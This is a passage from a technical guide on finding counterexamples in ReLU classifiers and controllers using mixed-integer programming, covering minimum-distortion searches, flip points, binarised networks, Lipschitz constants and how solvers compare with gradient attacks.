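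| Least confident input in a region | highest score minus second-highest | x′ lies in the region | x = 1.5, where m = 0.25 (for −0.5 to 1.5) |

All four vary a single input, but a search for sudden jumps in the output has to vary two inputs at once, so it needs a different set-up.

### The nearest input with a different answer

This search suits a tester who has no fixed tolerance. It returns a distance in the units of the input, so the tester can compare seeds or compare two networks on the same seeds.

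If the tester names the rival class, the input found depends on how the condition is written. Suppose three classes A, B and C have scores of 0, x − 1 and 2x − 4, and the seed is x = 0, where A wins. The nearest input with a different prediction is x = 1, where B ties with A. If the tester wants C, two conditions are common. *FormuEvo* and Tsay and colleagues require only that the named class score at least as high as the current one. C first does so at x = 2, but the scores there are 0, 1 and 0, so the network predicts B. Fischetti and Jo require the named class to beat every other class. Without their 20% margin, that condition gives x = 3, where B and C tie.

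The looser condition still gives a useful lower bound on the distance from the seed to any input that the network assigns to C. The smallest of these bounds over all rival classes is exactly the minimum distortion. If a third class scored higher than A at the point that gives this bound, it would have tied with A closer to the seed, so the bound would not be the smallest.

### The largest violation within a radius

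When a specification sets the tolerance, such as a sensor error of up to 5% per reading, the tester can fix the radius and search within it for the network's worst failure. *Optimization over Trained (and Sparse) Neural Networks* (2025) formulates this search with an L1 radius and one chosen rival class. The solver minimises the current class's score minus the rival's. If the minimum is negative, the solver returns the input where the rival leads by the most. If the minimum is positive, the rival's score is proved to stay below the current class's throughout the radius. The tester has to repeat the search for each rival class to rule out every wrong answer.

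The worst input in the allowed region is a poor measure of the distance to the decision boundary, because it often lies at the region's edge. In the example network it lies at −1.5, although the answer already changes at −1. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (Yousefzadeh and O'Leary, 2019) reports the same effect with gradient-type methods on photographs of ships and planes. For one ship, minimising the loss for "plane" within an L2 radius of 0.5 gave an image at distance 0.494, while a direct search for the boundary found a point at 0.178. Another image was 2.14 from the nearest boundary point found, so a search within 0.5 would have returned nothing and left its distance unknown.

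Tsay and colleagues ran both kinds of search on MNIST networks, with L1 distance and a one-hour limit per problem. The table shows how many problems the solver finished with the big-M encoding and with their own formulation, which used two groups of inputs. Each largest-violation row covers 100 images.

| Network | Search | Solved with big-M | Solved with two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 50 ReLUs | Largest violation, radius 5 | 100 | 100 |
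| Two layers of 50 ReLUs | Largest violation, radius 10 | 97 | 98 |
| Two layers of 50 ReLUs | Nearest input | 52 | 93 |
| Two layers of 100 ReLUs | Largest violation, radius 2.5 | 92 | 100 |
| Two layers of 100 ReLUs | Largest violation, radius 5 | 38 | 59 |
| Two layers of 100 ReLUs | Nearest input | 7 | 13 |

The nearest-input search was harder even though it was the only one in this table for which they first tightened the bounds with linear programmes. They attribute this to the lack of a radius, which leaves the bounds on the units loose. On the larger network, the nearest counterexamples lay at an average distance of 2.73, a little beyond the radius of 2.5 at which the solver finished every largest-violation problem. That average covers at most seven problems, and the two searches used different rivals (the second-highest class for the nearest input, a random class for the largest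 violation), but it suggests that the size of the region slows the solver more than the distance to the answer does. Starting from an attack's counterexample should therefore help a great deal.

A tester who only needs to know whether a violation exists can stop the solver once it has determined the sign of the smallest score difference. Stopping early let Tsay and colleagues handle larger networks. The hardest cases were at moderate radii, because at a large radius the solver easily finds a misclassified input.

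### Getting an optimum from a yes-or-no verifier

Complete verifiers usually return a yes-or-no answer, but there are two ways to make them optimise. The simpler way is bisection, which treats the verifier as a black box. To find the largest violation in the example network, a user could check whether m can fall below −1 within the radius, then −2, then −1.5, and so on until the range is narrow enough. Each call repeats much of the previous call's work.

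The other method modifies the verifier's search. Branch and bound normally stops at the first counterexample, but the modified version stores the best one found so far and continues until no remaining branch can contain one with a lower m. Suppose the verifier first finds x = −1.2, where m = −0.5. With h₂ switched off, m is at least 0.25 within the radius, so the verifier discards that branch immediately. In the other branch, the linear programme finds a minimum of m = −1.25 at x = −1.5, which ends the search. This method is usually faster than bisection, but it requires changing the verifier's code.

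If even this is too slow, the user can compute upper and lower bounds on the distance instead. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) used PGD for the upper bound and a relaxation without branching for the lower bound, each with a binary search over the radius. On MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the upper bound was 1.5 to 5 times the lower bound. Much of such gaps probably comes from the lower bound being too low. When Tjeng and colleagues computed exact L-infinity distances for small MNIST networks, the best lower bound from faster methods was less than half the true value.

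### Ties between two chosen classes

In *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) call any point on the decision boundary a flip point. For each seed, they look for the closest flip point between its predicted class and each of the other classes, which gives nine distances for a digit. This method suits questions about a particular pair of classes, such as what would have to change for a network to classify a benign tumour as malignant.

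With only two classes, the closest flip point is also the nearest input with a different answer, but with more classes these can be different points. In the three-class example above, A and C have equal scores only at x = 2, where B scores higher than both, so no flip point between A and C exists. A solver would report that the problem is infeasible, which means the network's answer never changes directly from A to C in the region searched.

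The set of distances can also show which classes the network confuses. One of Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's networks classified an 8 as a 3 with a softmax probability of 98%. The closest flip point was with "8", at a distance of 0.16. The next closest was with "5", at 0.56, and the one with "4" was at 2.16. For every misclassified training image that lay close to a flip point, the closest flip point was with the correct label, apart from ties after rounding.

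Their networks used smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs, and they searched with local optimisers. These took under a second per image on a 2017 laptop but could not guarantee that they had found the closest point. The several optimisers they compared usually gave the same answer, but for fewer than 5% of the images, some found a closer point than others. For a ReLU network, a mixed-integer programme can prove that a point is the closest.

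### The least confident input in a region

The last objective needs no seed. The user defines a region, such as a range for each sensor, and the solver looks for the input in it with the smallest gap between the two highest scores. One way is to solve a separate programme for each ordered pair of classes. Each programme minimises the first class's score minus the second's, subject to the first class scoring at least as high as all the others. With ten classes, this means solving 90 programmes and choosing the input that gives the smallest result.

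If a decision boundary runs through the region, the smallest gap is zero at every boundary point, so the solver returns an arbitrary one. In the example network, a search over the full range could return either −1 or 2. The objective is more informative where the network gives the same answer throughout, because the solver then finds the inputs with the smallest margin. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, in *Maximal Robust Neural Network Specifications via Oracle-guided Numerical Optimization*, call such inputs the weakest points. They draw a box around a correctly classified input, with a separate range for each pixel, and find the weakest points for each rival class that comes close. The slopes of the scores at these points indicate which sides of the box can move outwards without letting in a counterexample. The resulting boxes were on average 5.1 times as wide as those from earlier methods,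 but took 19.9 times as long to compute.

A search without a seed works poorly on raw pixels. Fischetti and Jo used a solver to find images that activate individual hidden units as strongly as possible, letting every pixel take any value. The solutions were provably optimal but showed no recognisable pattern. Searching without a seed is better suited to a controller with a few physical inputs, where every combination within the ranges could plausibly occur.

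### How the distance measure shapes the answer

Suppose the score difference at the seed is 0.7, and that raising three pixels reduces it by 4, 2 and 1 per unit of change. The cheapest way to reach a tie depends on the distance measure:

| Distance | Change to each pixel | Distance from the seed |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.175, 0, 0 | 0.175 |
| L2 | 0.133, 0.067, 0.033 | 0.153 |
| L-infinity | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 |

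Under L1, a unit of change adds the same distance in every pixel, so the solver changes only the pixel with the most effect. If that pixel can only rise by 0.1, the solver then raises the next one by 0.15. Under L-infinity, only the largest change counts, so once one pixel has moved by 0.1, the others can move as far without adding to the distance. The examples that Tsay and colleagues show for a 9 that has to become a 4 also have a few strong changes under L1 and many faint ones under L-infinity.

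L1 is a reasonable model of dead pixels or a mistyped field, while L-infinity is a reasonable model of sensor noise that affects every reading. Distances under the two measures are not comparable. For example, changing each of 784 pixels by about 0.006 gives an L1 distance of 5 but an L-infinity distance of only about 0.006.

L-infinity distances also depend on how many inputs the network reads. *Model-based feature selection for neural networks* (2023) measured the L-infinity distance to a randomly chosen wrong label for 100 images of clothing. When a small network read only 50 selected pixels instead of all 784, the average distance rose by almost 90%, while the network's accuracy fell by less than 10%. Part of that increase may be because small changes add up over fewer pixels.

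When features have different units, their scaling matters as much as the choice of distance measure. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary searched census records for the smallest change that would alter a network's prediction of whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They scaled age and the other numerical features to run from 0 to 100, and represented each category, such as a race or a type of employer, as a feature with the value 0 or 1. Replacing one race with another therefore has an L2 distance of √2, about the same as changing age by 1.4 years. For one person, the closest flip point changed race, employer type and marital status, but reduced the working week only from 60 hours to 59.8. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary questioned the influence of race on the prediction, but also called their scaling suboptimal and recommended that people who know the field set the distances. A user can do this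 by giving each feature its own weight in the objective.

### Keeping the inputs realistic

Several kinds of constraint keep the solver from returning inputs that could never occur. The simplest are ranges, such as 0 to 1 for a pixel. Counts, such as the number of children or rooms, can be whole-number variables. Categories are one-hot encoded, with one binary variable per option and a constraint that these variables sum to 1. These discrete features made Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's searches slower on the census data, where they took about five seconds, than on images, where they took under a second.

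Constraining each feature separately does not rule out impossible combinations. Among people with lower incomes in the census data, 2.5% of the closest flip points changed husband to wife, and a third of those also changed female to male. If the tester considers a male wife an error in the record, the constraint "wife + male ≤ 1" excludes that combination.

Constraints can also hold some features fixed. *Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries* (2020) calls the resulting points constrained flip points and proposes them as a tool for auditors. An auditor could compute the closest flip point with race held fixed and again with race free to change. If the second is much closer and the scaling is sensible, the network's decision depends on race.

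Physical laws can be included as constraints if they are linear in the variables the solver chooses. For example, the parts of a mixture must add up to 100%. Similarly, if two position readings p₁ and p₂ are a tenth of a second apart and the speed v is constant between them, then p₂ = p₁ + 0.1v. If the time between the readings could also vary, the law would contain a product of two variables and the programme would no longer be linear. The user could solve the programme for several fixed intervals instead, but the proofs would cover only those intervals.

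The user can also specify how the input may change instead of limiting each pixel separately. To change brightness and contrast, the model sets every new pixel to αxⱼ + b, where xⱼ is the old pixel value. This expression is linear because xⱼ is a constant and the solver chooses only α and b. Tjeng and colleagues mention convolutions of the original image, which include many kinds of blur. With a three-by-three blur, each new pixel is a weighted average of nine old ones, so the solver chooses nine weights instead of 784 pixels. Rotation does not fit this linear form because pixel values do not change linearly with the angle. A tester can rotate the seed by a list of fixed angles and test each result, but this proves nothing about the angles in between.

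If the main concern is how much of the input changes, the search can also limit the number of changed pixels, as Fischetti and Jo point out. This limit needs a binary variable bⱼ for each pixel, the constraint δⱼ ≤ bⱼ and a cap on the sum of the bⱼ. For a 28-by-28 scan, this adds 784 binary variables to those for the ReLUs, so it can make the search much slower.

### When no formula describes a realistic input

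Nobody knows a set of linear inequalities that describes "looks like a real photograph". The most common substitute is to stay close to a real seed image, which works for small changes but doesn't describe photographs further away.

Another approach is to search the inputs of a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers z, called a latent vector, into an image. The search looks for the z closest to the seed's latent vector for which the classifier changes its answer on the generated image. If the generator is piecewise linear, the user can encode both networks as one. However, the generator adds its own unstable units, perhaps more than the classifier has, and many generators end in a tanh or sigmoid that does not fit the encoding, so a search without proofs is often the only option. Even an exact search would cover only the images that this generator can produce, and some of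 those may not look real either. A small change in z can also cause a large visible change in the image.

A compromise that takes less computation is to build images from a fixed set of patterns, x′ = x + Bv, where the columns of B are the patterns and the solver chooses their strengths v. This adds no binary variables, and smooth patterns prevent the isolated specks that L1 searches tend to produce, although people still have to look at the resulting images. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary did something similar by describing each digit with 100 wavelet coefficients, which measure light and dark at different scales, instead of 784 pixels.

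### Getting many different inputs

Running the same programme twice usually returns the same input, or one very like it. To get another, the user can exclude the pattern of on and off units that the solver has already found. If the first solution has the settings a*, the new constraint counts how many binary variables differ from it:

Σ (1 − aᵢ) over the units that were on + Σ aᵢ over the units that were off ≥ 1

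In the example network, the first answer, x = −1, has a = 1. The constraint becomes 1 − a ≥ 1, so a must be 0, and the solver returns the other boundary point, x = 2. In a large network, the second input can be almost identical to the first, because two neighbouring pieces of the network's function may differ in only one unit. Raising the 1 on the right-hand side to 10 or 20 forces more units to differ, but the new image may still look the same.

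Requiring a minimum distance ρ from earlier answers is more direct but takes more computation. Under L-infinity, at least one pixel must differ by ρ or more, upwards or downwards. The model needs two binary variables per pixel to record which pixel differs and in which direction, or 1,568 for a 28-by-28 scan, and another 1,568 for every further answer to avoid. The search can also return an input that is not on the boundary. If the example search must stay at least 0.5 away from x = −1, it returns x = −1.5, the nearest remaining input that the network gets wrong. Adding the condition m = 0 moves the answer to the boundary at x = 2. For L1 searches, freezing the pixels that the previous answer changed and solving again may be enough.

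Varying the seeds and target classes is the easiest way to get variety, and it adds no constraints. A hundred seed digits with nine target classes each give 900 separate searches, which can run in parallel. A tester can also interpret how these searches differ, whereas the differences between two activation patterns for the same seed may be uninterpretable.

### Choosing seeds

The right seeds depend on whether the tester wants to measure the network or find its failures. To estimate the average minimum distortion, the seeds should be a random sample of the inputs expected in use, or an equal number from each class if rare classes matter. Tsay and colleagues used the first 100 test images, as did *Model-based feature selection for neural networks*. This is simple and leaves no room for picking favourable images. If the tester selects seeds because they seem fragile, the average will understate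 the network's robustness.

Seeds near the boundary are a sensible place to start searching for failures, but softmax probabilities identify them poorly. In Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's MNIST experiment, more than 73% of the misclassified images had a softmax probability of at least 80%. On a set of breast tumour measurements, every misclassified test case had a probability of at least 97.4%. Distance to the closest flip point separated the misclassified tumours from the correctly classified ones much better, averaging 0.022 for the misclassified and 0.103 for the correctly classified.

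Seeds should be chosen using a quick estimate of their distance to the boundary, since computing exact distances would use up the solver time that careful selection is meant to save. An obvious estimate divides the score difference by its slope at the seed. On the ship and plane photographs, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found that a formula of this kind underestimated larger distances, sometimes by a factor of 20 or more. Moving the image in the direction of the slope until the answer changed was far more accurate, giving on average 1.06 times the distance to the closest flip point they had found. For 7% of the images, the path left the valid pixel range before it reached the boundary. These figures come from a smooth two-class network and may differ for ReLU networks. The search takes only a few runs of the network per seed and, when it succeeds, also gives the solver a starting counterexample.

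The second-highest-scoring class at the seed is a good first guess for the nearest rival, though only a search over all rivals can confirm it. If some mistakes are more serious than others, the tester should target the classes involved, even when they are further away. For example, the tester of a medical classifier should search for malignant tumours classified as benign, even if the classifier's nearest error may be to confuse two harmless conditions.

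## Finding inputs near jumps and steep changes

Testers often want inputs where a small change has a large effect, and they tend to call all of these discontinuities. The word covers four different things, which need different searches.

- The label jumps at every decision boundary. The scores of a ReLU network change continuously, but argmax turns a tiny change in them into a different answer. The searches described so far find these points.
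- The scores themselves jump if the network contains units that can output only a few fixed values, such as 0 and 1.
- A continuous network can be so steep that it behaves like a jump. For example, 100·max(x, 0) − 100·max(x − 0.01, 0) uses only two ReLUs and climbs from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 0.01.
- The function that the network has to learn may jump, as when a controller switches the brakes on at a certain distance. A continuous network must then be wrong somewhere near the switch.

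### Networks whose scores jump

A step unit outputs 1 if its input is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. Consider a classifier with one input x between −3 and 3 and the score difference m = 1 − 2·step(−x − 1). At the seed x = 0, the step is off and m = 1. At x = −1, the step switches on and m drops to −1, so the classifier's answer changes at a distance of 1 from the seed. The slope of m is zero everywhere except at x = −1, where it is undefined. FGSM and PGD therefore have no direction to follow and stay at the seed. Random restarts would soon find the change here, because a third of the range lies beyond it, but in 784 dimensions the inputs with a different answer may be too rare to hit by chance.

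A step is easy to encode because the binary variable h that records the switch is also the unit's output. The input z = −x − 1 lies between −4 and 2, so the constraints are z ≤ 2h and z ≥ −4(1 − h). The condition m ≤ 0 becomes 1 − 2h ≤ 0, which rules out h = 0. With h = 1, z must be at least zero, and the nearest feasible x is −1. However, the relaxation is weak because it also allows h = 0.5, which satisfies the condition and permits every x from −2 to 1. That range includes the seed, so the bound on the distance stays at zero until the solver branches.

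The score difference in this example jumps from 1 to −1 without passing through zero, so a search that requires an exact tie would find nothing. The tester has to require m ≤ 0 instead.

A similar encoding works for networks that round their values to a few levels. If z is measured in rounding steps, the rounded value is an integer k with k − 0.5 ≤ z ≤ k + 0.5. Finer rounding gives the solver more values of k to branch on.

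### Binarised networks

Binarised networks restrict both the weights and the outputs of hidden units to −1 and +1, which saves memory and power on small devices. In *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks*, Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina (2018) compared three ways of attacking them. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 100 to 500 units, or three to five hidden layers of 100, on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. For 100 test images from each dataset, they searched within an L-infinity radius of the image for the input at which the class originally ranked second led the class originally ranked first by the most.

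The mixed-integer programme worked only on the smallest problems. At a radius of 0.01, the solver took 27 seconds on average on networks with two layers of 100 units and 777 seconds on networks with two layers of 200. As the radius grew, most runs reached the limit of 1,800 seconds. Khalil and colleagues blame this largely on the programme's weak relaxation.

Khalil and colleagues used a repeated FGSM as their gradient baseline. To get a slope, it replaced each step function in the network with a ramp that rises from −1 to 1, then followed the slope of this altered network. The altered network can behave very differently from the original. When the researchers varied one input of a small binarised network, its two class scores changed differently from those of the ramp version, so the slope was little help in choosing a direction.

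Their own method, IProp, splits the problem into layers and works backwards. It first uses the last layer's weights to determine which value of each hidden unit would help the target class. It then picks a few units that have the wrong value, initially 5% of the layer, and uses a solver to find a pattern in the previous layer that would correct them while keeping the units that are already right. It repeats this down to the pixels, where the solver looks for a permitted change that produces as much of the first layer's pattern as possible. Finally, it runs the new image through the real network and keeps it if the output has moved towards the target class. Each solver problem involves one layer and takes a few seconds.

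IProp changed the network's label more often than FGSM on nearly all the networks and radii. FGSM made little progress after about 30 seconds, and IProp typically passed FGSM's best result soon afterwards. Starting IProp from an image that FGSM had found in five seconds could raise IProp's success rate considerably. However, when IProp fails to change a label, that does not prove the label is safe.

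Kim and Luedtke (2025), in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, work forwards through the layers instead and do obtain proofs. Before the main search, they check whether any input in the region can switch each unit on, and whether any can switch it off. If either is impossible, the unit's value is known and the solver doesn't have to branch on it. They then look for rules about pairs of units, such as "units 3 and 8 are never both on". These checks are quick because each involves a single layer and no big-M constraints.

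The method was tested on nine MNIST networks with 200 to 1,100 hidden units, with a one-hour time limit and mostly L1 distance. The table covers 445 questions about whether a label can change within a given radius. Its times and branch counts are geometric means.

| | Standard constraints | With known units fixed | With fixed units and pair rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions settled | 376 | 388 | 431 |
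| Time | 212 s | 41 s | 26 s |
| Branches explored | 9,228 | 78 | 7 |

All three columns already include another of Kim and Luedtke's improvements. Earlier work solved a separate programme for each of the nine rival digits, but they add a binary variable for each rival and let the solver choose among them. On the largest network, this change alone raised the average radius they could prove safe from 0.64 to 2.17, and adding fixed units and pair rules raised it to 3.88. A radius of 3.88 is still a small change to an image, roughly equal to turning four black pixels white.

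### Why a point exactly at a jump is unreliable

A search for the nearest jump usually returns an input for which some unit's pre-activation is exactly zero, which is where the encoding and the real network are most likely to differ.

The first cause is the convention for step(0). In the example above, step(0) = 1, so x = −1 is the nearest input with a different answer. If step(0) were 0, there would be no nearest one, because −1.1, −1.01 and −1.001 would all change the answer but −1 would not. Solvers do not accept strict inequalities, and the two constraints on h allow either value when z = 0. The constraints that Khalil and colleagues print also allow either value there. A solver picks whichever value gives a better objective, so it may report that an input changes the network's answer when it does not.

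Tolerances cause the same problem slightly further from the jump. A solver that permits errors of one part in a million may accept x = −0.9999995 as satisfying −x − 1 ≥ 0. An error of this size changes a single ReLU's output by no more than the error itself, but in the step network it switches m between −1 and 1. Even without a solver, two computers that add the same numbers in different orders can round the sum to opposite sides of zero.

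One remedy is to require every step's input to be at least 0.0001 or at most −0.0001. The tester can then trust the point found, but a proof no longer covers inputs that fall in the gap. Kim and Luedtke avoid this loss by using the way image files store pixels, as multiples of 1/255. Their networks' weights are −1, 0 or 1 and the biases are whole numbers, so a first-layer sum can take only certain evenly spaced values. The strict condition "below the threshold" then means "at or below the last permitted value before it". This creates a gap of thousandths instead of millionths, and no valid image falls inside it. However, this requires a whole-number variable for every pixel.

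### The largest change between two nearby inputs

In a continuous network, the solver can look for steep places by comparing two inputs. The user encodes the network twice with the same weights, once for x and once for x′, and solves

maximise F(x′) − F(x), subject to |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ δ for every input j.

F may be a class score, a score difference or a control signal. Swapping x and x′ turns the largest rise into the largest fall, so one search finds both.

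For the one-input network from the earlier sections, m = 2.5 − 0.5·max(x + 3, 0) − 3·max(−x − 0.5, 0) rises with a slope of 2.5 up to x = −0.5 and then falls with a slope of −0.5. With δ = 0.3, the largest change in m is 0.75, for example between x = −1 and x′ = −0.7.

Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, measured how well this search scales when x can be anywhere in the input space. They used small networks that predict a car's fuel consumption, with δ = 0.001.

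| Hidden ReLUs | Exact search | Their approximation | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.1 s | 0.3 s | 13% |
| 16 | 0.8 s | 1 s | 32% |
| 32 | 74 s | 5 s | 40% |
| 64 | unfinished after 24 h | 50 s | unknown |

Tjeng and colleagues could search networks with thousands of ReLUs because they stayed close to a seed input, where few of the ReLUs were unstable, meaning able to be either on or off. Here both inputs can lie anywhere, so most units are unstable, and each unstable unit needs a binary variable in both copies of the network. Confining x to a small region around a seed should recover much of the lost speed, but the result then holds only for that region.

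The two-copy encoding also has a very loose relaxation. Even if x and x′ are identical, the relaxation can give a ReLU different outputs in the two copies. Wang and colleagues limit this by adding variables for the difference between the copies at every unit. If a ReLU's input rises by 0.1, its output rises by between 0 and 0.1, whatever the input was, and linear constraints can enforce this approximately. In their two-input example, the true change in the output lies between −0.2 and 0.2. The ordinary relaxation allows changes from −2.85 to 1.5, while adding difference variables narrows the range to −0.275 to 0.275.

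Their approximation keeps binary variables for only some units and solves the network a few layers at a time. For an MNIST network with 5,824 hidden ReLUs, this took 3.5 hours to prove an upper limit on the change in each score. For the two scores they report, the limit was just under three times the largest change that PGD found around the images in the dataset, so the true maximum could be anywhere between the two.

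### The steepest slope

A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of the change in output between two inputs to the distance between them. For a ReLU network, it is the steepest slope of any linear piece in the region searched. It gives a quick lower bound on the distance to the boundary. If the score difference is m and the constant is L, no boundary point can be closer than m/L. In the one-input network, L = 2.5 and the seed at x = 0 has m = 1, so the bound is 0.4, while the nearest boundary point is 1 away.

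*Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) computes L with a mixed-integer programme called LipMIP. It needs only one input because it encodes both the network and the calculation of its slope. In the one-input network, the slope is −0.5·a₁ + 3·a₂, where a₁ and a₂ are 1 if the corresponding ReLU is on and 0 if it is off. Over the range from −3 to 3, the first ReLU is always on, so the slope can only be −0.5 or 2.5. A cruder method multiplies together the most that each layer can magnify a change. This gives 3.5 because it ignores the terms' opposite signs and adds 0.5 and 3. In deeper networks, calculating the slope involves multiplying other slopes by on/off variables such as a₁ and a₂. LipMIP uses bounds on those slopes to turn the products into linear constraints.

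Jordan and Dimakis compared their exact values with other estimates within an L-infinity distance of 0.1. They used networks with three hidden layers of 20 ReLUs that distinguish the digit 1 from the digit 7.

| Method | Time | Error in L |
|---|---|---|
| LipMIP (exact) | 69 s | 0 |
| Its linear relaxation | 0.2 s | +39% |
| FastLip (upper bound) | 0.002 s | +63% |
| Product of layers (upper bound) | under 0.001 s | +213% |
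| Steepest slope at random points | 0.3 s | −42% |

These errors differ between networks. On networks trained on synthetic data, the linear relaxation overestimated L by 362%. CLEVER, a statistical estimate, was 37% too low on the digits and 28% too high on the synthetic data, so a tester could not know whether to correct it up or down.

A network with sixty ReLUs is tiny, and a better algorithm is unlikely to remove the problem entirely. Jordan and Dimakis prove that, under a standard assumption about the difficulty of 3-SAT, no fast method can guarantee an estimate within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the size of the network. The later paper *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem* (2024) uses quadratic constraints to bound the constant from above and below, and gives conditions under which the bounds are exact. The July 2026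 review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* still presents LipMIP as the way to get exact values for L1 and L-infinity distances.

Software can compute the wrong slope where a ReLU's input is zero. The formula 2x − max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0) equals x everywhere, so its slope is 1, but Jordan and Dimakis point out that the PyTorch library returns 2 at x = 0. They prove that almost every ReLU network lacks the arrangement of kinks that causes this error in their method, provided the solver may choose any slope from 0 to 1 for a ReLU whose input is zero.

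A large L does not always mean a large effect. The two-ReLU ramp at the start of this section has a slope of 100, but its output never changes by more than 1. If x moves by 0.1, the slope gives a bound of 10 on the change in output, while the two-copy search would return the true maximum of 1. If the tester knows how large the disturbances are, the two-copy search is therefore more useful than L.

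### A score difference that protects every input

For a classifier, the tester usually wants to know whether the label can change, not just how far a score can move. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, look for the most confident input whose label a given disturbance can still change. They maximise the difference at x between the score of the current class and that of the highest-scoring other class, while requiring the same difference to be zero or negative at the disturbed input x′. Searching for the closest pair of inputs with different labels would not help, because without a seed the smallest distance is zero.

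In the one-input network, with disturbances of up to 0.3, the answer is x = −0.7. Its score difference is 0.75, and moving it to −1 produces a tie. Every input with a score difference above 0.75 therefore keeps its label under such disturbances, so checking a new input against this bound takes a single run of the network. The bound is set by the steep side of the network, which makes it conservative on the gentle side. At x = 1, for example, the score difference is only 0.5, but the boundary is a full unit away.

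The tool VHAGaR speeds up the search by finding units that must behave alike in both copies of the network. If the disturbance blacks out a small square, all the other pixels are equal in x and x′. Any first-layer unit that takes input only from those pixels has the same value in both copies and needs one binary variable instead of two. If the disturbance can alter every pixel, there are no such equalities at the input. VHAGaR also runs a gradient-based attack on many images at once to give the solver a good starting bound and likely values for the binary variables.

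On an MNIST network with 540 units, tested on images that had a patch blacked out, VHAGaR found the exact bound in 72 seconds. With the encoding alone, the gap between the upper and lower bounds was still large after ten minutes. Across all tests, with a three-hour limit, VHAGaR's bounds ended 1.9 apart on average, compared with 154.7 for Marabou, a general-purpose verifier.

Contrast changes are linear around a known seed but quadratic here, because the solver chooses both the contrast factor and the pixels. As in other searches without a seed, the solver may also choose meaningless noise, so the bound is valid for real images but may be much higher than necessary for them.

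### When the function being learned jumps

Suppose a network has to output a braking signal that is 0 when the car ahead is far away and 1 when it is closer than 10 metres. A continuous network's output at 10 metres cannot be close to both 0 and 1, so on at least one side of that point its error reaches 0.5 or comes arbitrarily close to it. More training data can narrow the band of distances where the error is large, but cannot eliminate the error. If the network's slope is at most L per metre, the band in which the error exceeds e is at least (1 − 2e)/L metres wide. With L = 5 and e = 0.1, that is 16 centimetres. A search for the largest error would therefore return an input near 10 metres, where no continuous network can avoid a large error. The tester should exclude a narrow band around 10 metres from the search, or measure how wide the band of large errors is.

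A classifier that chooses between "brake" and "do not brake" can reproduce the jump exactly, because its label jumps too, but its decision boundary may be in the wrong place. Suppose a car must brake when the gap d, in metres, is less than the distance it travels in two seconds at speed v, so d < 2v. This switching surface is linear, so it can be written directly into the programme. The solver maximises 2v − d, subject to "do not brake" scoring at least as high as "brake". If the network has learned to brake when d < 1.8v + 1, and speeds go up to 30 metres per second, the solver returns v = 30 and d = 55. At this point the network only just fails to brake, although the car is 5 metres inside the limit. The reverse search, for needless braking, maximises d − 2v and returns a stationary car with a gap of 1 metre. It makes sense to search for the two errors separately because their consequences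 are very different.

A surface made of several flat pieces needs a binary variable or a separate programme for each piece. A surface may also be curved, as when braking distance grows with the square of the speed. The tester can then fix the speed at each of several values, or approximate the curve with straight segments that all lie on one side of it, so that any proof errs in a known direction. Some controllers also have memory. For example, a thermostat may switch the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. Between those temperatures, the right answer depends on whether the heating is already on, so the search must include that state as a binary input.

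The tester should label each input found by applying the true rule, both for tests and for retraining. Copying the seed's label is unsafe here even for tiny changes, because the seed may lie on the other side of the switch. If the rule exists only as a simulator, the solver cannot encode it, but the tester can search for the network's own boundary and run the simulator at the points found.

Wang and colleagues use a bound on a network's output to support a safety claim about a simulated car, which follows another car and must keep its distance between 0.5 and 1.9. A network estimates the distance from a camera image, and a linear controller uses the estimate to set the acceleration. They proved that the car stays within its limits if the estimate is never wrong by more than 0.14. With their two-copy method, they also showed that changing each pixel by up to 2/255 moves the estimate by at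 most 0.0568. Adding 0.0730 for the network's ordinary error gives 0.1298, just under the 0.14 limit. But 0.0730 is only the largest error on the dataset, so the argument as a whole is not a proof.

In more than 1,000 minutes of simulation with FGSM-altered images, changes of 2/255 never pushed the error past 0.14. With changes of 10/255, about 17% of the simulations reached an unsafe state.

This controller has no switch, but if it had one, the same bound would show where an estimation error could cause a wrong decision. For example, if the car began emergency braking at an estimated distance of 0.7, an error of up to 0.1298 could cause a wrong decision only at true distances between about 0.57 and 0.83, so a tester would concentrate on images from that range.

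## Choosing between a solver and a gradient-based attack

Whether a solver's proof is worth the wait depends on how much gradient-based attacks miss. Several groups have measured this by running solvers and attacks on the same small networks.

### A gradient run on the example network

The one-input example network shows how a gradient-based attack can miss the nearest boundary point. Its score difference is m = 2.5 − 0.5·max(x + 3, 0) − 3·max(−x − 0.5, 0), the seed is x = 0, and the two classes tie at x = −1 and x = 2. At the seed, m falls gently to the right, so an attack that follows the slope moves right and reaches the boundary at x = 2, twice as far away as the boundary point at x = −1. To the left, m rises from 1 to 1.25 at x = −0.5 before dropping steeply, and this drop cannot be detected from the slope at the seed.

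The CW attack fails in the same way, even though its objective penalises distance. With squared distance, it minimises x² + c·max(m, 0). To the right of the seed, this is smallest at x = c/4 for c below 8, so the attack stops short of the tie. Once c reaches 8, it returns x = 2, where the objective is 4. The objective is only 1 at x = −1, but descent from the seed never reaches that point.

Now suppose PGD may move up to 1.2 from the seed. If it starts at the seed, it ends at x = 1.2, where m is still 0.4, so it finds no counterexample. A random start helps only if it lands left of the peak at −0.5. That stretch is 0.7 long and the whole region is 2.4 long, so one uniform random start succeeds 29% of the time, and at least one of ten starts succeeds about 97% of the time.

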